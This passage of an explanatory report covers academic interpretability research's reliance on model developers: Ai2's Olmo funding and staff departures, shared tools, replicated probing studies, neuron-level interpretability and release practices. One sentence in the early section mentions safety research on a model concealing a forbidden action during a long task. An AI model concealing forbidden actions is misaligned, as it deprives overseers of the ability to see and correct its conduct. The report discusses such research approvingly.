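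Small base models seem to do better. On Ai2's own tests, Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3 3B, an open model from Hugging Face trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points from the four smaller models, which suggests the series is regular enough for studying the effects of size.

How much the gap matters depends on the research question. A researcher can use a weak model to study when models learn to track the previous token. Fully open models are least adequate for the work safety researchers most need them for, such as studying how a model conceals a forbidden action during a long task. That work requires a model that can do the task, and post-training probably has a large effect on such concealment.

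### The money and staff behind Olmo

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on larger models than a non-profit could afford. The chair of the board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to ask whether such research was the best use of donations. He also said that all of Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded.

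Microsoft then hired Farhadi and much of the Olmo team. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo project and its former co-leader, Hanna Hajishirzi. Lambert also left Ai2. Ai2 had only about 200 people when Farhadi left, so it could not easily replace that much experience.

Anonymous sources told GeekWire that changes in Ai2's funding contributed to the departures. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen arranged before his death. The foundation used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget but is moving to funding separate proposals. The sources expected it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A foundation spokesperson replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the foundation was still working out its strategy.

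Ai2 also has $152 million over five years for open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. A June 2026 copy of the NSF's *Research Infrastructure* record shows that the award runs until July 2030 and that the agency had committed $18.1 million so far. About three-quarters of the public share therefore still depended on later decisions. This is not a sign of trouble, because public agencies often commit money for long projects in instalments.

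The immediate danger to Olmo seems to have passed. A new computing cluster came online in May, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead the project's research. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, and Olmicro followed at the end of November. Olmo's future after 2026 is harder to predict, because training a large successor would need continued support from a foundation that may prefer to fund applications, or from the NSF and Nvidia.

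Academics who switch from Gemma to Olmo therefore still depend on a developer, Ai2. It has no commercial reason to withhold a model, but it can lose its staff to companies that pay more. If Ai2 stopped releasing models, outsiders with the hardware could still use its data and code to train a modified version of Olmo, which they could not do with an abandoned Gemma or Llama model.

Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves, because universities can plan beyond a product cycle and pursue questions that bring in no revenue. Those are good reasons for universities to train models of Olmicro's size. But universities that tried to build frontier models would face the problem Hilf described, because they are also non-profits and few have as much money for AI as Ai2.

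### Shared machines and software

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) and Neuronpedia remove much of academics' need for their own hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, would fill 21 H100s. If a public service loaded it once and let many groups run experiments on it, each group would not have to buy its own processors. But both services only provide access to weights that developers have already published.

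If a developer hosted a closed model for researchers instead, academics would depend on both the company and its government. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A similar order could end a hosted experiment even if the company wanted to continue it.

Shared software makes it easier to move an experiment from one model to another. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt. A researcher assembles an experiment from standard steps, such as recording activations, switching off a component or steering with an SAE latent. The framework builds on several existing libraries, including NNsight, so researchers spend less time converting one library's output into another's format.

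Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it by repeating two published studies. One examined how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That study had identified three attention heads that help move the name to the end of the sentence. The team replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, and replacing those of the same three heads lowered the model's preference for "Mary" the most. But setting all three to their average output barely changed the preference, from 3.484 to 3.520, so that test did not show that the model needs these heads.

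The other study had found a direction in Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. When the team added this direction to the activations for false statements, it closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's "true" and "false" scores, compared with 0.85 in the original study. The team could check both studies years later because OpenAI and Meta had published the models' weights.

### Reading neurons directly

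Academics would depend less on SAE suites if they could understand a model through the parts it already has. The obvious candidates are the neurons in its feed-forward blocks. In the simplest design, such a block computes

    output = W_out g(W_in x)

where x is the block's input. The matrix W_in turns x into a longer list of numbers, and the function g changes each number separately. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron, and W_out holds the direction that each neuron adds to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 altogether. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

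Two publications from late 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. For example, a neuron might be positive on French text and negative on legal text. A researcher who looked only at the strength of its response would find a mixture of the two, but sorting the passages by sign would separate them.

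Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Such a neuron could still have several meanings, as long as only one applies in any given context. Anthropic's finding is therefore compatible with Cammarata's but does not confirm the 90% figure.

If these results hold for other models, they would remove several of the choices that developers now make for academics. Neurons come with the weights, at every layer and in both the base and tuned versions. Nobody has to pick a dictionary width or an L0. Two groups that download the same model study the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained from different seeds can differ in most of their latents. A researcher could try to trace a refusal through the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3.5-27B, for which Alibaba released no transcoders.

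Neurons also have disadvantages. They cover only the feed-forward blocks, so a researcher would need another method for attention. Many more neurons than SAE latents are usually active on a token, which could make an explanation long even if each part is clear. If 10% of the neurons in a model like Llama 3.1 8B were still mixed, about 46,000 would remain hard to interpret. Cammarata's estimate also comes from a single model, and the steering studies showed that such results can generalize badly. Above all, reading a neuron requires the model's weights, or a host that lets researchers record it.

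### Changes in research and release practice

Researchers and institutions have suggested, or shown the need for, several changes that cost less than training a new model. Some groups have already partly adopted them.

| Practice | Who makes the case for it | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a finding on several model families | Trott, who argues that the usual models are an unrepresentative sample | Some research teams, such as Da Silva and colleagues with 14 families |
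| Publish several random seeds | Paulo and Belrose, through their evidence that SAEs differ between seeds | EleutherAI for small Pythia models; Google for a few SAE settings |
| Publish the training data | Stanford HAI and Ai2 | Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss AI Initiative |
| Use standard licenses | Google, when it changed the terms for Gemma | Google for Gemma 4; Alibaba for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
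| Give notice before withdrawing access | The researchers who objected to the loss of Codex | OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers after the complaints |
| Keep independent copies | Neuronpedia, in case its own site closes | Neuronpedia, which published its code and data |

Academics can start testing on several model families without anyone's permission. Linear probes and steering vectors require only the weights, and a linear map can sometimes transfer a direction from one model to another, so adding a second family to a study of directions takes little extra work. Adding one to a study of circuits may require training a new set of transcoders. Journals and conferences could reasonably ask for a second family in studies of directions and accept narrower claims from studies of circuits.

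Academics can also retrain a small SAE with a second seed, since Kroonen's single-layer SAE took only about four hours to train. A group that bases its main conclusion on one latent could spend a few more hours checking whether the latent reappears. Retraining a whole suite is better left to the developer, which already has the activations on disk.

Training data is the hardest item to obtain. Stanford HAI has set its own standard at "Open Science", the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. This tier requires the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough description of it that outsiders can audit. Allowing a description could help a developer that can't legally redistribute some of its text. An academic couldn't use the description to retrain an SAE on the same data, but could use it to judge whether a concept missing from the SAE was likely to be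 rare in that data. Google and Alibaba have released neither the data nor such a description for the models that most SAE research uses.

Advance notice of withdrawal would help only with hosted models and tools. Neuronpedia's default limit for natural language autoencoders is equivalent to 1,920 tokens an hour, so one user with 30 days' notice could generate about 1.4 million tokens of explanations. That might be enough to finish a study, but it wouldn't allow anyone to repeat the study later. A company would lose little by promising a month's notice, except when a security problem or a government order requires it to act immediately.

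Independent copies protect far more research for very little money. The widths and layer counts in *Qwen-Scope* imply that Alibaba's 544 SAEs have about 253 billion parameters in total. They would take up half a terabyte at 16-bit precision and one terabyte at 32-bit, so a university library could keep the full suite on a single portable drive. The Qwen team put the files on Hugging Face and ModelScope, but Alibaba owns ModelScope, so only the Hugging Face copy is on an outside site.

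Licenses affect whether an archive can keep a model permanently. An archive can keep Google's SAEs indefinitely, but it would have to delete the Gemma 3 weights they depend on if Google ended the archive's license after a breach. Gemma 4, Olmo and Pythia have Apache 2.0 licenses, so an archive could keep their weights and tools together without that risk.
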